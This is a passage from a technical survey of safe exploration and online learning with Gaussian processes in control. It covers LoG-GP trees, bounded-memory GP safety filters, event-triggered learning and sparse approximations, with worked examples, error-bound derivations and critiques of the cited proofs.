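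Murali and colleagues ran CoLSafe-MDP on the terrain with the same settings as on the synthetic grid, including L = 0.08. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, this assumes that a cell next to a 29-degree slope is never steeper than about 32 degrees. They do not show that the terrain meets this condition. If it does not, the safety theorem does not apply, despite the method's clean record there.

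### An exact GP on the same grid

Murali and colleagues contrast their constant-time update with the cubic computation time of GPs. A GP can also benefit from a finite set of states, but the paper does not compare against a GP that does. The operation counts below come from the standard GP formulas, not from measurements.

On D states, everything that a GP can compute from the data fits into a list of D estimates μ(s) and a table P(s, s′) of covariances, which record how strongly the uncertainties at two states are related. At the start, P contains the kernel values. When the rover measures y at state j, the program sets

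μ(s) ← μ(s) + P(s, j) · (y − μ(j)) / (P(j, j) + σ²),

P(s, s′) ← P(s, s′) − P(s, j) · P(j, s′) / (P(j, j) + σ²),

using the old values on the right-hand side. It never needs the earlier measurements, and the result is the exact GP. In the earlier example of a repeated trial, two such updates give the same variance as the matrix inverse. The table has D² entries, so an update takes order D² operations, however large n is. All D variances then stand on the table's diagonal, and the learner needs no further computation to query them.

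In *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, Mandl and Kekkonen (2026) used this kind of recursion for a function that drifts over time. They ran it on a laptop, without using its graphics processor, for 10,000 rounds on a 20 × 20 grid, the same size as Murali and colleagues' synthetic grid. Their formulas reduce to the two above when the drift is zero. *Resource-Efficient Distributed Recursive Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a related method that stores the GP at a fixed set of locations but can also use measurements taken between them.

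| Per update | D = 400 | D = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact GP, table entries to change | 160,000 | 2.56 million |
| Running totals, 13 states within λ | about 90 operations | about 90 operations |
| Memory for the GP table | 1.3 MB | 20 MB |
| Memory for the running totals | 13 kB | 51 kB |

CoLSafe-MDP therefore saves computation in two ways. Because the set of states is finite, the time per update does not grow with n, and this is also true of a GP. Locality then reduces the work from all D² pairs of states to the few states within λ. A GP cannot simply skip the distant pairs, because it uses their covariances to account for redundant measurements.

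At ten billion operations a second, changing 2.56 million entries takes about a quarter of a millisecond. SNO-MDP spent 10.73 seconds exploring Mars, enough time for about 20,000 exact updates of both functions. Using this recursion in a GP baseline might have removed much of the difference in exploration time, but only an experiment could show how much.

The advantage of local updates increases with the size of the grid. For 8,000 candidates, the GP table takes 512 megabytes and each update changes 64 million entries. For 64 million candidates, as on the earlier six-dimensional grid, the table would take about 33 petabytes, while the running totals would fit into 2 gigabytes. The learner would still have to search the safe set and plan over millions of states. Wachi, Wei and Sui write in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* that earlier safe exploration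 methods have been difficult to apply to large real problems. Their method instead learns how reward and safety depend on features that the agent's sensors can detect nearby.

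## Dividing the data among small Gaussian processes

The running totals of CoLSafe-MDP and the exact GP update on a grid both need a list of all states before learning starts. For a robot arm with seven joints, that list would have 10¹⁴ entries even with only ten values for each joint's angle and speed, which is too many to be practical. Lederer and colleagues' 2021 method, the locally growing random tree of GPs (LoG-GP), instead divides the data among many small GPs, each covering one region of the space and holding a limited number of data points. They designed it for controllers that learn how a machine moves while it is running.

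### How the tree grows

The tree starts as a single GP that takes in every data point. When it holds N̄ points, the leaf capacity, the program divides them between two new GPs, though the method also allows more than two. The program picks the coordinate along which the points are most spread out and places a dividing plane at their mean. The old node then stores only the plane's position, and the new GPs become the leaves below it. A leaf that fills up splits the same way.

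Each plane has a narrow overlap zone around it. A point outside the zone always goes to the leaf on its own side. Inside the zone, the program picks a side at random, and the probability of going right rises linearly from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge. For example, if the plane is at 0.50 and the zone runs from 0.45 to 0.55, a point at 0.30 always goes left, and a point at 0.52 goes right with probability 0.7. A new data point moves down the tree this way until it reaches a leaf, and only that leaf's GP has to change.

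To answer a query, the program weights the leaves' estimates by the same probabilities. If the left leaf estimates 0.36 at the position 0.52 and the right leaf estimates 0.40, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.388. In a deeper tree, a leaf's weight is the product of the probabilities along its branch, so the program can skip everything below a branch whose probability is zero. Because the weights change gradually, the combined estimate is continuous from one region to the next. A leaf has weight only where it can receive data, because the random draws that assign data to leaves use the same probabilities.

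### Logarithmic growth and its conditions

Lederer and colleagues prove that an update takes order log n steps and a prediction order log² n, both "in probability". Here, "in probability" means that, for some constant c, the chance that the tree is deeper than c · log n tends to zero as the data grow, though a single run can still produce a deeper tree.

The theorems require that each child have at least a fixed chance of receiving the data that reach its parent, and that a query fall into only a few overlap zones on its way down the tree, since each zone sends it along both branches. The program can enforce the second condition by narrowing the zones as the tree grows. The first is harder to guarantee because the proof assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, but a moving machine's positions follow one another along a path.

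Lederer, Maier and colleagues (2020) describe the method's forerunner in *Real-Time Regression with Dividing Local Gaussian Processes*. They note that the order of the data affects the shape of the tree and that the worst-case update time grows linearly with n. If a machine moves steadily in one direction, for example, every new point lands in the outermost leaf. When leaves hold at most 100 points, that leaf splits after every 50 new points, and each split adds a level. After 10,000 points the tree has about 200 levels, whereas a balanced tree would have seven or eight.

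At this size the extra levels add little computation, because each step down the tree takes only a comparison and perhaps a random draw. Nearly all the computation happens inside the leaves, and the theorems leave it out by treating the leaf capacity N̄ as a constant.

| Step, with a million data points | Growth | N̄ = 100 | N̄ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending a balanced tree | log(n/N̄) | about 14 levels | about 11 levels |
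| Adding a point to a full-sized leaf | N̄² | 10,000 operations | 1 million |
| Splitting a leaf into equal halves | N̄³ | 83,000 operations | 83 million |
| Variance at one position, per active leaf | N̄² | 10,000 operations | 1 million |

An exact GP would need about 10¹² operations to add the next point. Splitting a 100-point leaf takes about eight times as long as an ordinary update. A split happens at most once every 50 updates, so it adds little to the average update time, but a control loop has to leave time for one in every cycle.

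### Why the leaves' error bounds carry over

Let wₘ(x) be the weight of leaf m at position x, μₘ(x) its estimate and βₘ(x) its error bound. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the true value f(x) equals the weighted sum of copies of itself. Subtracting the combined estimate μ̃(x) gives

|f(x) − μ̃(x)| = | Σ wₘ(x) [ f(x) − μₘ(x) ] | ≤ Σ wₘ(x) |f(x) − μₘ(x)| ≤ Σ wₘ(x) βₘ(x).

The first inequality holds because errors of opposite sign can only cancel, and the second holds because each leaf's error is within its own bound. If the left leaf in the example has an error bound of 0.10 and the right leaf 0.06, the combined bound is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.072. Because the combined bound is a weighted average, it is never wider than the worst active leaf's bound, but it is never narrower than the best one's, even though the two leaves together have more data.

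The weighted average in the example is called a mixture of experts. Lederer and colleagues also tested a generalised product of experts, which gives more weight to leaves with less uncertainty. Its weights also add up to 1, so the same argument applies. A third rule, the robust Bayesian committee machine, also uses the GP's uncertainty before any data. Its weights generally do not add up to 1, and the error theorem does not cover it.

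The main theorem's bounds for the individual leaves assume that the unknown function is a random draw from the GP, so the failure probability δ accounts for randomness in both the function and the noise. An appendix gives a version for a fixed function with a known bound B on its RKHS norm, which is closer to SafeOpt's assumptions. Every leaf can use the same B, because restricting a function to a smaller region cannot increase its norm.

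The main theorem covers every point of a continuous region, so it needs no candidate list. Its proof places a grid over the region, applies a union bound to the grid points and uses Lipschitz constants to bound the error between them. A finer grid reduces the error between points but increases the multiplier on the standard deviation. The paper's control simulation uses a grid spacing of 10⁻¹⁰ and δ = 0.05. For a two-dimensional region 20 units wide and 25 leaves, this gives a multiplier of about 11, compared with the constant 2 that SafeOpt programs commonly use.

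That figure includes a factor of 2 that appears in the proof but is missing from one term of the printed theorem. In another apparent misprint, the appendix takes the square root of the RKHS multiplier, whereas the bound for a single GP uses the multiplier itself. Using either formula as printed could give error bounds that are too narrow.

### Sharing out the failure probability

The combined bound requires the bounds of all leaves to hold at once, so Lederer and colleagues allow each of the M leaves a failure probability of δ/M. In the simulation's setting, going from 10 leaves to 10,000 increases the multiplier by only about 6 percent.

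This division of δ covers the tree at one fixed time. A guarantee for a whole run also has to cover leaves that have since split. If the program recomputed δ/M after each split, every new version of the tree would add another chance of failure, and the total could exceed δ.

Limiting the size of the tree solves this problem. *GPgym* (2024), a MATLAB program that offers LoG-GP as a remote service, lets the user set the maximum number of local GPs and of points in each. A binary tree that grows to M leaves has only 2M − 1 nodes, including those that were split, so each node can have a failure probability of δ/(2M − 1). Each node's bound must then hold at all times, which RKHS bounds based on supermartingales can provide.

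The dividing planes also bring back the selection problem of the nearest-neighbour method. Each plane lies at the mean of the points in the leaf it divides, so later points help determine which leaf keeps an earlier measurement, and the learner may have chosen those points because of that measurement. The proof applies the standard GP bound to each leaf as if this selection had not happened. A controller has the same problem, because its estimates affect how it steers the machine and therefore where it measures next.

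One repair is to fix all possible planes before the run, for instance by halving the region along each coordinate in turn. A point's leaf then depends only on its position and its random draws. This repair follows from the supermartingale argument, but the LoG-GP papers neither propose nor test it. It could make the tree less balanced, though the 2020 paper gives some reason to expect a modest loss. When Lederer and colleagues split at the middle of the data's range instead of the mean or median, the prediction error and update time changed by less than 10 percent.

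### Near a boundary and after a split

Just outside an overlap zone, the estimate comes from a single leaf, so even nearby data on the other side of the plane have no effect on it. If 100 measurements lie close to a plane and half of them go to the other leaf, the variance due to noise doubles and the error bound widens by about 40 percent. A leaf with no data returns the GP's initial estimate and full initial uncertainty. In both cases the bound widens to account for the missing data, so a leaf with little data does not by itself endanger the guarantee.

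SafeOpt's intersection step would prevent this widening, because it keeps the narrower interval from before the split. This is justified only if the bounds hold for the whole run, which again requires dividing δ suitably. The LoG-GP controller has no intersection step and must take new measurements instead. Lederer and colleagues think uncertainty is very unlikely to increase after a split in practice, and suggest placing the planes well away from the newest data point.

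### Speed and accuracy on recorded data

Lederer and colleagues tested LoG-GP on three recorded datasets. SARCOS contains 44,484 measurements from a robot arm, each with 21 input coordinates. The other two cover social media activity (583,250 points, 77 coordinates) and household electricity use (2,048,380 points, 11 coordinates). The program predicted the value at each data point before using that point to update the model. Each leaf could hold up to 100 points.

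Among the other methods that could update after every point, the incremental sparse spectrum GP performed best. It approximates the kernel with a fixed number of random waves, here 200. Errors in the table are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the measured values, and the LoG-GP results use the mixture of experts.

| Dataset | LoG-GP: query, update | Sparse spectrum GP: query, update | Error: LoG-GP, sparse spectrum GP |
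|---|---|---|---|
| SARCOS | 0.12 ms, 0.17 ms | 0.17 ms, 1.6 ms | 3.1%, 3.1% |
| Social media | 0.19 ms, 0.18 ms | 0.19 ms, 1.7 ms | 8.8%, 10.0% |
| Electricity | 0.12 ms, 0.15 ms | 0.16 ms, 1.9 ms | 0.50%, 0.34% |

LoG-GP's updates were about ten times faster, and they took no longer with two million points than with 44,000. The logarithmic growth was too small to see because few leaves were active at once. The overlap zones were at most 1 percent as wide as the data in the leaf. On SARCOS, a query used fewer than two leaves on average and never more than 12. The 2020 paper gives an upper limit of 2^d leaves for small overlaps, or about two million in 21 dimensions.

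Update times on SARCOS varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.21 milliseconds, which is larger than their average. The paper does not give the maximum, which a control loop has to allow for. Memory use also keeps growing, because LoG-GP stores all the data. About 1 gigabyte was enough for the social media dataset, for which the full matrix of an exact GP would take 2.7 terabytes.

The 2021 benchmark does not include an exact GP, but the 2020 paper does. In the 2020 paper, Lederer and colleagues predicted the torques at all seven joints of the SARCOS arm. The exact GP had the lowest error at every joint, and the tree with a capacity of 100 had about 1.3 to 6 times as much error. At the first joint, the error was 3 percent for the exact GP, 7 percent for the tree with a capacity of 500, and 8 percent for the tree with a capacity of 100.

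A second test used 112,761 measurements from a robot arm that pushed flasks with changing fill levels. The smaller capacity did slightly better here at two of the five joints and about equally well at the others. Both trees predicted more accurately than most of the other fast methods at every joint. These benchmarks measure average accuracy and how well the predicted uncertainty fits the data, but not how often the true function leaves the proven error bound, because that would require knowing the function.

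### From model error to tracking error

SafeOpt tests complete controller settings and certifies each one before the trial. The LoG-GP controller instead learns the machine's dynamics so that it can follow a reference trajectory supplied by the engineer. The model uncertainty then has to be converted into a limit on the machine's distance from the reference.

The theorem concerns machines whose last equation of motion has the form

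rate of change = f(x) + u,

where x contains the position and its derivatives, f is unknown and u is the control input. The controller subtracts its estimate μ̃(x) to cancel f(x) and adds a feedback term that pulls the machine toward the reference. If the estimate were exact, the tracking error e would die out. The remaining model error f(x) − μ̃(x) disturbs this process.

To limit the disturbance, the proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V = eᵀPe, where the matrix P depends on the feedback gains. With p as the last column of P and β(x) as the error bound of the model,

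dV/dt ≤ −‖e‖² + 2 ‖e‖ ‖p‖ β(x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever ‖e‖ is larger than 2‖p‖β(x), so V falls whenever this holds. For the gains in the paper's simulation, 2‖p‖ is about 0.15, so if the model error is at most 0.1, V falls until the tracking error reaches about 0.015.

The controller also uses this inequality to choose when to measure. If the tracking error is no longer large enough to guarantee that V falls, the controller takes a new measurement at the current state, which reduces the model's uncertainty there. It stops measuring once the tracking error is within the accuracy the engineer asked for. After a split, one measurement may not be enough, so the controller keeps adding data until the uncertainty in every active leaf is low enough. The controller needs no initial data, but the theorem requires that it can take a measurement at any moment and finish the update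 before the machine's state changes.

By the theorem, the tracking error converges with probability at least 1 − δ to the ball of radius 2‖p‖β̄, where β̄ is the model accuracy the engineer specified. The inequality alone gives a slightly weaker result. V decreases everywhere outside the ball, so the error keeps returning to the ball, but between returns it can move as far out as the level of V allows.

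Lederer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) derive a tracking bound for a similar controller in *Networked Online Learning for Control of Safety-Critical Resource-Constrained Systems based on Gaussian Processes*. Their bound includes the missing factor, which is the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. For the gains of the 2021 simulation, this factor is about 4.5, which would raise the limit in the example from 0.015 to 0.067.

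Such a limit can keep a machine safe if the engineer already knows where the hazards are. If the reference passes an obstacle at 10 centimetres and the position error stays below 2 centimetres, the machine keeps at least 8 centimetres of clearance. However, the theorem limits the error only after the machine has converged, and it does not help to discover an unknown constraint. SafeOpt learns the constraint from trials but assumes that the machine can run a certified setting. A LoG-GP could in principle supply SafeOpt's intervals too, with δ divided over all nodes and the planes fixed in advance.

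### The pendulum simulation

Lederer and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated pendulum-like system that had to follow a growing spiral for 200 seconds. The system started about 9 units from the reference. LoG-GP, with a leaf capacity of 100, took about a third more measurements than an exact GP (1,741 versus 1,310). After roughly 120 seconds, the exact GP's computations took longer than the time between measurements, while LoG-GP stayed fast enough.

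This comparison probably exaggerates the limits of an exact GP. With 1,310 data points, an incremental update takes about 1.7 million operations, or 0.17 milliseconds at ten billion operations a second. The control loop ran 1,000 times a second, so the update would have finished within one cycle. This suggests that the program refitted the whole GP with a fresh factorisation, which takes about 75 milliseconds, or was slow for some other reason.

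The theorem assumes that the controller can react immediately, but the simulated controller could measure only once per millisecond. Lederer and colleagues therefore used a stricter error threshold, so that it measured earlier than the theorem requires. The error significantly exceeded this threshold a few times, but after the initial phase it always stayed within the original limit.

### Exoskeletons and rehabilitation robots

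A wearable robot has little memory, but LoG-GP's data keep accumulating. In the 2022 paper, Lederer and colleagues simulated an arm exoskeleton that could store 4,000 data points, or 40 seconds of data at 100 measurements a second. It kept the rest on a remote server.

Dividing the data into leaves makes this arrangement possible, because the controller needs only the leaves near the next part of the movement. The tracking bound gives how far the arm may stray from its reference. The server samples random states within that distance of the reference, finds which leaves are active there and sends their data before the arm arrives. Half of the local memory holds the current leaves, and the other half is for transfers.

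The exoskeleton tracked its reference as accurately as with unlimited memory when the connection carried 10,000 data points a second with a 0.1-second delay. At 1,500 points a second, learning had to stop after 45 seconds because the memory was filling up. With the fast connection but a one-second delay, learning stopped after 31 seconds. The tracking error then stopped falling but stayed well below the error without learning. Updates took 0.3 milliseconds on average.

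Tesfazgi and colleagues used a LoG-GP as the tree of small GPs in their rehabilitation robot. They tested it with nine healthy participants and imitated an impairment by showing them only the direction of the handle on the screen, not its distance from the centre. The robot assisted with weak feedback, strong feedback, or weak feedback plus the learned model of the person's forces.

With weak feedback alone, four participants hit the edge of the workspace, and eight runs failed. Strong feedback tracked most accurately but also applied the largest forces. The learning controller tracked far better than weak feedback and applied much smaller maximum forces than strong feedback.

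The experiment is good evidence that LoG-GP is fast enough for a real control loop. It does not test the error bound, because the program adjusted each leaf's kernel after every data point and the theorem assumes a fixed kernel. Tesfazgi and colleagues also left out a formal stability analysis, and the device had its own force limit to protect the participants.

### Small GPs without splitting

LoG-GP divides the space along one coordinate at a time. *Streaming Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness in many dimensions and proposes another method, SkyGP. SkyGP gives each small GP a centre, the average position of its data, and assigns each new point to the GP whose centre is most similar to it according to the kernel. To save time, it searches only a limited list of GPs around the one it used last,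 and it drops GPs from the search when they have not contributed for a while.

SkyGP has two variants. When the chosen GP is full, SkyGP-Fast starts a new GP at the new point, while SkyGP-Dense can instead replace the point farthest from the centre. Replacing a point uses less memory but requires a new factorisation. Yang and colleagues report that SkyGP has better accuracy, speed and control performance than existing methods.

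The fast variant avoids LoG-GP's occasional slow update, because it never splits a GP and every addition takes at most order N̄² operations. It also removes the selection problem that moving planes cause, because each point stays in the GP it joins on arrival, so the positions of later points cannot change which data it shares a GP with. In the dense variant, later points can push earlier ones out, and the noise in a measurement may again influence whether the GP keeps it.

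Yang and colleagues state that SkyGP inherits the guarantees of exact GPs. The weighted-average argument supports this for combination rules whose weights add up to 1, provided each small GP has a valid bound. For a guarantee over the whole run, δ must also cover the chance that the bound fails for any GP the program ever creates. In the fast variant, the number of GPs can keep growing with the data.

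## Keeping a bounded summary of the data

LoG-GP limits the size of each small GP but keeps every data point, so its memory use grows throughout the run. A learner with fixed memory can either keep at most p data points and delete the rest, or compress all the measurements into a fixed-size summary. Deletion leaves an exact GP on the remaining points. Compression uses every measurement but changes the estimate, so the error bound for an exact GP no longer applies.

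### A safety filter with 100 data points

Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, use a GP of fixed size to keep a moving machine inside a safe region. The engineer describes the region by a function ψ of the machine's state x, which is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. The controller may let ψ fall, but only slowly when the machine is close to the edge:

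dψ/dt ≥ −α · ψ(x), with a constant α > 0.

Under this condition, ψ can approach zero but never drop below it. The function ψ is a control barrier function if the machine always has a command that meets the condition.

Consider a cart at distance x from a wall, so that ψ(x) = x. Its velocity is w(x) + u, where u is the command and w is an unknown drift. The GP gives an estimate μ(x) of the drift and an error bound β(x). To be safe, the controller has to assume the worst drift within the bound, which turns the condition into

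u ≥ β(x) − μ(x) − αx.

A safety filter changes an ordinary controller's proposed command as little as possible to satisfy this inequality. With α = 2 per second, an estimated drift of zero and an error bound of 0.05 metres per second, a cart 10 centimetres from the wall may approach it at up to 0.15 metres per second.

In both of Gutierrez and Hoagg's simulations, the GP holds p = 100 points and takes in a new measurement every millisecond. Half of the points describe the machine's present surroundings and the other half describe the rest of the region. When a measurement arrives, the program moves the local point with the least weight in the current estimate to the other half. It then deletes the most redundant point in that half, which is the one whose kernel values with all the stored points have the highest sum. The program also stores the inverse of the matrix H and updates it for the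 deleted and added points, which takes order p² operations and avoids a fresh factorisation.

### Why the error bound survives deletion

Deleting data can bias an estimate if the noise in a measurement influences whether the program keeps it, as the nearest-neighbour method showed. Gutierrez and Hoagg's error bound avoids this problem by assuming that the noise never exceeds a known limit ρ. For a function with RKHS norm at most B, the bound is

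β(x) = s(x) · √( B² + p − yᵀH⁻¹y ),

where s(x) is the GP's standard deviation and H contains ρ² in place of the noise variance.

The reason lies in what a GP estimate minimises. Among all functions h in the RKHS, the estimate has the smallest value of

‖h‖² + Σ (yₜ − h(xₜ))² / ρ²,

and this smallest value is yᵀH⁻¹y. The true function has a norm of at most B and misses each measurement by at most ρ, so its value is at most B² + p. The difference between the two values limits how far apart the two functions can be, and s(x) converts this into a distance at the point x. No probability enters the argument. The bound therefore holds for any p measurements, even if somebody picks them after looking at the noise.

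The drawback is that averaging helps less. Even if 100 measurements at one point agree exactly, they could all contain the same error of size ρ, so the bound stays at about ρ or above. The bound therefore also covers a sensor with a constant offset, which the CoLSafe proof does not allow. Gutierrez and Hoagg describe the noise as normally distributed with standard deviation ρ and also as never larger than ρ. These cannot both be true, because normal noise exceeds its standard deviation about a third of the time. An engineer who relies on the theorem would need to set ρ to a hard limit on the noise.

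The theorem also assumes that the machine can carry out commands of any size. In one simulation, a pendulum had to swing almost to a limit of 45 degrees on each side. In each full swing of about 12.6 seconds, the program takes in about 12,600 measurements and keeps 100. The pendulum stayed within its limit, and the model error stayed within its bound. Gutierrez and Hoagg also ran the filter with the error bound fixed at its initial value, about twenty times the largest unknown acceleration along the reference. The pendulum again stayed within its limit, but the filter kept it from following the reference near that limit.

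### Storing a point only when the bound is too wide

A controller can also save memory through event-triggered learning, in which it stores a measurement only when the current error bound is too wide for the task. *Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning* (Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) applies this to a machine that has to follow a reference.

Umlauft and Hirche combine the errors in position and its derivatives into one number r. Like the LoG-GP controller, their controller takes a measurement when the model is no longer accurate enough to guarantee that the tracking error shrinks. With a feedback gain k, this happens when the model's error bound β(x) reaches k|r|. If the measurement is exact, the bound at the current state drops to zero and |r| starts to shrink again. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the tracking error then tends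 to zero. With noisy measurements, it settles within a distance of zero that is proportional to the noise level. They also prove that there is a minimum time between two stored points, so the controller never has to store infinitely many points in a finite time.

In a 100-second simulation with a circular reference, the event-triggered controller stored 51 points and took 5 seconds of computing time. A controller that stored a point every half second ended up with 200 points and took 11 seconds. Despite the extra data, it frequently violated the condition β(x) < k|r| because it did not add points when they were needed. Both controllers multiplied the standard deviation by a constant 7 instead of the theoretical factor.

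Event-triggering does not limit memory by itself. Once the stored points cover the reference trajectory, the controller needs few new ones, but it keeps adding data if the trajectory keeps entering new areas. Umlauft and Hirche prove that, with exact measurements, the controller can delete every point except the latest and still converge. It then has to measure more often because it can't reuse old points when the trajectory repeats.

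### Choosing points from an archive

*Smart Forgetting for Safe Online Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Umlauft, Beckers and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that keeps all stored points in an archive but uses only a few for prediction. After each new measurement, the method selects an active set of, for example, ten points. It starts with the newest point, which keeps the error bound small enough at the current state. It then adds archived points one at a time until the set is full, each time choosing the point that most reduces uncertainty along the next stretch of the reference trajectory.

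In a simulation with a gradually widening swing, this selection method needed 36 measurements, compared with 63 for a method that chose points to cover a grid evenly. On a two-joint robot arm, the root-mean-square tracking error was 0.010, compared with 0.028 with randomly chosen active points and 0.045 when the controller had no learned model.

Only the prediction takes a fixed amount of computation here. The archive keeps growing, and the program searches all of it to fill each place in the active set, so a selection takes at least order n operations. Selections are rare, about one for every hundred predictions in the robot experiment, but Umlauft and colleagues still capped the archive at 80 points to keep the arm's control loop at 1,000 cycles a second. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover this cap.

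Their theorem allows noisy measurements, so the selection problem returns: a measurement's noise can influence whether later points displace it from the active set. The proof applies the usual probabilistic GP bound to the active set without addressing this. If the noise has a hard limit, the bound in Gutierrez and Hoagg's paper would solve this problem, since it holds however the points are selected. The two proofs together imply this, but neither paper tests the combination.

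### Returning to a region after its data are gone

Suppose the cart drives away from the wall for a while and the program deletes all the data from near the wall. The standard deviation there returns to its initial value, which raises the error bound, say from 0.05 to 0.50 metres per second. The bound is still valid, so the cart stays safe when it returns, but the closest the filter lets it stand still is now 25 centimetres from the wall instead of 2.5. As the cart approaches again, it repeats the old measurements, so the bound shrinks and the safe area grows back.

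High uncertainty is more dangerous when the cart is already close to the wall. At 10 centimetres from the wall and with an error bound of 0.50, the filter requires the cart to retreat at 0.30 metres per second or faster. If the motor can reach only 0.25, no command satisfies the filter. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, note that most methods handle this case by assuming that a safe backup controller exists. Their method instead lets the system collect more data while it operates.

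The deletion rule determines which regions the machine loses data about. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) lists three common rules: delete the oldest point, the point farthest from the current state, or the point that contributes least information. Deleting the farthest point keeps data about the machine's current surroundings, but a machine that moves back and forth between two places would lose its data about one while it is at the other. Deleting the least informative point spreads the remaining data more evenly. *Comparison of Data Reduction Criteria for Online Gaussian Processes* (2025) evaluates several such rules on benchmark functions and recorded data, and proposes tests that reject redundant points before the program stores them. A machine that archives deleted points can reactivate them when it returns to a region,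 but then its memory is not bounded.

SafeOpt can keep its safe set even if the program deletes the data behind it, because its intersection step stores an interval for each candidate and function. For 8,000 candidates and two functions, the intervals have 32,000 endpoints, which take 256 kilobytes. The stored intervals remain valid as long as the error bounds hold for the whole run and the functions do not change. If the arm's joints wear out, a candidate that was certified as safe may no longer be safe. A learner that kept only recent data and recomputed its intervals would be more likely to detect this.

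A machine moving through a continuous space has no such list of candidates. Its filter recomputes the bound from the stored points, so the area the machine can use depends on which points the program has kept.

### Compressing the data with inducing points

Instead of deleting measurements, a program can describe all of them in terms of m reference locations, known as inducing points. GPs of this kind are called sparse GPs. Let K_S be the table of kernel values between the inducing points and k_S(a) the list of kernel values between them and a candidate a. The program represents the candidate by m numbers,

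z(a) = K_S^(−1/2) k_S(a),

and keeps a table V and a vector v:

V = σ²I + Σ z(aₜ) z(aₜ)ᵀ,

v = Σ z(aₜ) yₜ.

The estimate is z(a)ᵀV⁻¹v. A new measurement adds one term to each sum, and updating V⁻¹ takes on the order of m² operations, regardless of how many measurements came before. Every measurement contributes to the estimate, including those far from any inducing point.

The danger is that a summary can understate uncertainty. One version, the subset of regressors, uses the variance σ² z(a)ᵀV⁻¹z(a). Far from all the inducing points, z(a) is close to zero, so this variance is also close to zero where it should be largest. Researchers call this error "variance starvation". Suppose there is one inducing point and one measurement at the same place, with k(a, a) = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and a candidate whose kernel value with that place is 0.1. The exact GP gives a standard deviation of 0.996 at the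 candidate, and the subset of regressors gives 0.045. A safe learner that used the smaller number could certify the candidate as safe with almost no evidence.

Another version, the deterministic training conditional (DTC), adds the part of the candidate that the inducing points do not capture:

s̃²(a) = k(a, a) − z(a)ᵀz(a) + σ² z(a)ᵀV⁻¹z(a).

In the example, this gives the same 0.996 as the exact GP.

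### Fourier features

A program can also approximate the kernel with a fixed number of waves. A list of m sine and cosine values then replaces z(a) for each candidate, and the rest of the computation is the same. The frequencies do not depend on the data, so the program can fix them before the first trial. The sparse spectrum GP in the LoG-GP benchmark used random frequencies.

In 2018, Mutný and Krause improved on random frequencies by using a quadrature rule, which approximates an integral by a weighted sum over selected points, to choose the frequencies. According to *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching* (Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues, 2019), the remaining approximation error is negligible, and Mutný and Krause could prove that an optimiser using these features finds good solutions. The method works only for kernels that depend on the difference between two candidates,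 and the number of waves grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten frequencies per coordinate, there are 1,000 combinations in three dimensions and a million in six, where the table V would have 10¹² entries. The method can therefore handle many dimensions only if the function is a sum of parts that each depend on a few coordinates.

### Adaptive sketching and the effective dimension

Calandriello and colleagues' algorithm, BKB (budgeted kernelized bandit), uses the data to determine both the number and the position of the inducing points. It maximises a reward by always trying the candidate with the highest upper bound. After each trial, it redraws the inducing points at random from all past trials, including each with a probability proportional to its current variance s̃². It is therefore more likely to include trials where the reward is still uncertain, and rarely includes repeated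 trials of a well-explored candidate.

The number of points that this requires depends on the effective dimension, which measures how many independent things the data have determined about the function:

d_eff = Σ s²(aₜ) / σ² = Σ ρᵢ / (ρᵢ + σ²).

The first sum runs over the trials and the second over the eigenvalues ρᵢ of the kernel table K. An eigenvalue much larger than σ² adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. If the learner repeats the same trial a thousand times, K has a single nonzero eigenvalue and the effective dimension stays below 1. If it runs a thousand trials at unrelated places and the noise is low, the effective dimension is close to 1,000.

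BKB needs at most d_eff inducing points, up to logarithmic factors. For D candidates, Calandriello and colleagues give time per step of order D · d_eff² and memory of order D · d_eff, compared with D · n² and D · n for an exact GP. The algorithm as printed also goes through all past trials whenever it redraws the points, which takes time that grows with n. On a finite candidate set, the program can avoid this by storing only the number of trials and the sum of the results for each candidate.

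BKB requires a fixed list of candidates. *Ada-BKB* (2021) extends BKB to continuous domains by refining a partition of the space during learning, and proves a performance guarantee of the same order as BKB's.

### Do approximate GPs lose their guarantees?

In the LoG-GP paper, Lederer and colleagues write that the error bounds of exact GPs do not extend to inducing-point and variational methods, which "prevents the usage in safety critical applications". They add that Fourier features would need impractically many waves to be safe. Umlauft and colleagues made a similar point about sparse GPs in 2020, and Lederer and colleagues wrote again in 2022 that efficient online approximations lack guarantees.

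The exact bound does not carry over, and using it with the subset of regressors would be unsafe, as the example above shows. However, Calandriello and colleagues prove confidence intervals specifically for the approximation in BKB, which appeared two years before LoG-GP. Compression widens the error bound by a calculable amount.

For inducing points that the engineer fixes before the run, the following bound can be derived from the formulas above and the technique of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all candidates and all times,

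β(a) = s̃(a) · [ B · (1 + √R / σ) + √( 2 ln( √G / δ ) ) ],

where G is the determinant of V/σ² and B is the RKHS norm bound. The number R measures how much of the data the inducing points fail to capture. It is the largest eigenvalue of the difference between the exact kernel table and its approximation, and it is never larger than the sum of k(aₜ, aₜ) − z(aₜ)ᵀz(aₜ) over all the trials, which a program can keep as a running total. If the inducing points capture everything, R is zero and the formula becomes a bound for the exact GP.

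With a fixed set of inducing points, R can keep growing. Suppose σ² = 0.0025 and each trial adds 0.0001 to R. The part of the bound that contains B doubles after 25 trials and is eleven times its original size after 2,500. The bound remains valid but certifies less and less. Calandriello and colleagues observe a similar weakness in optimisation, where a fixed approximation can keep an algorithm from ever settling on the best candidates.

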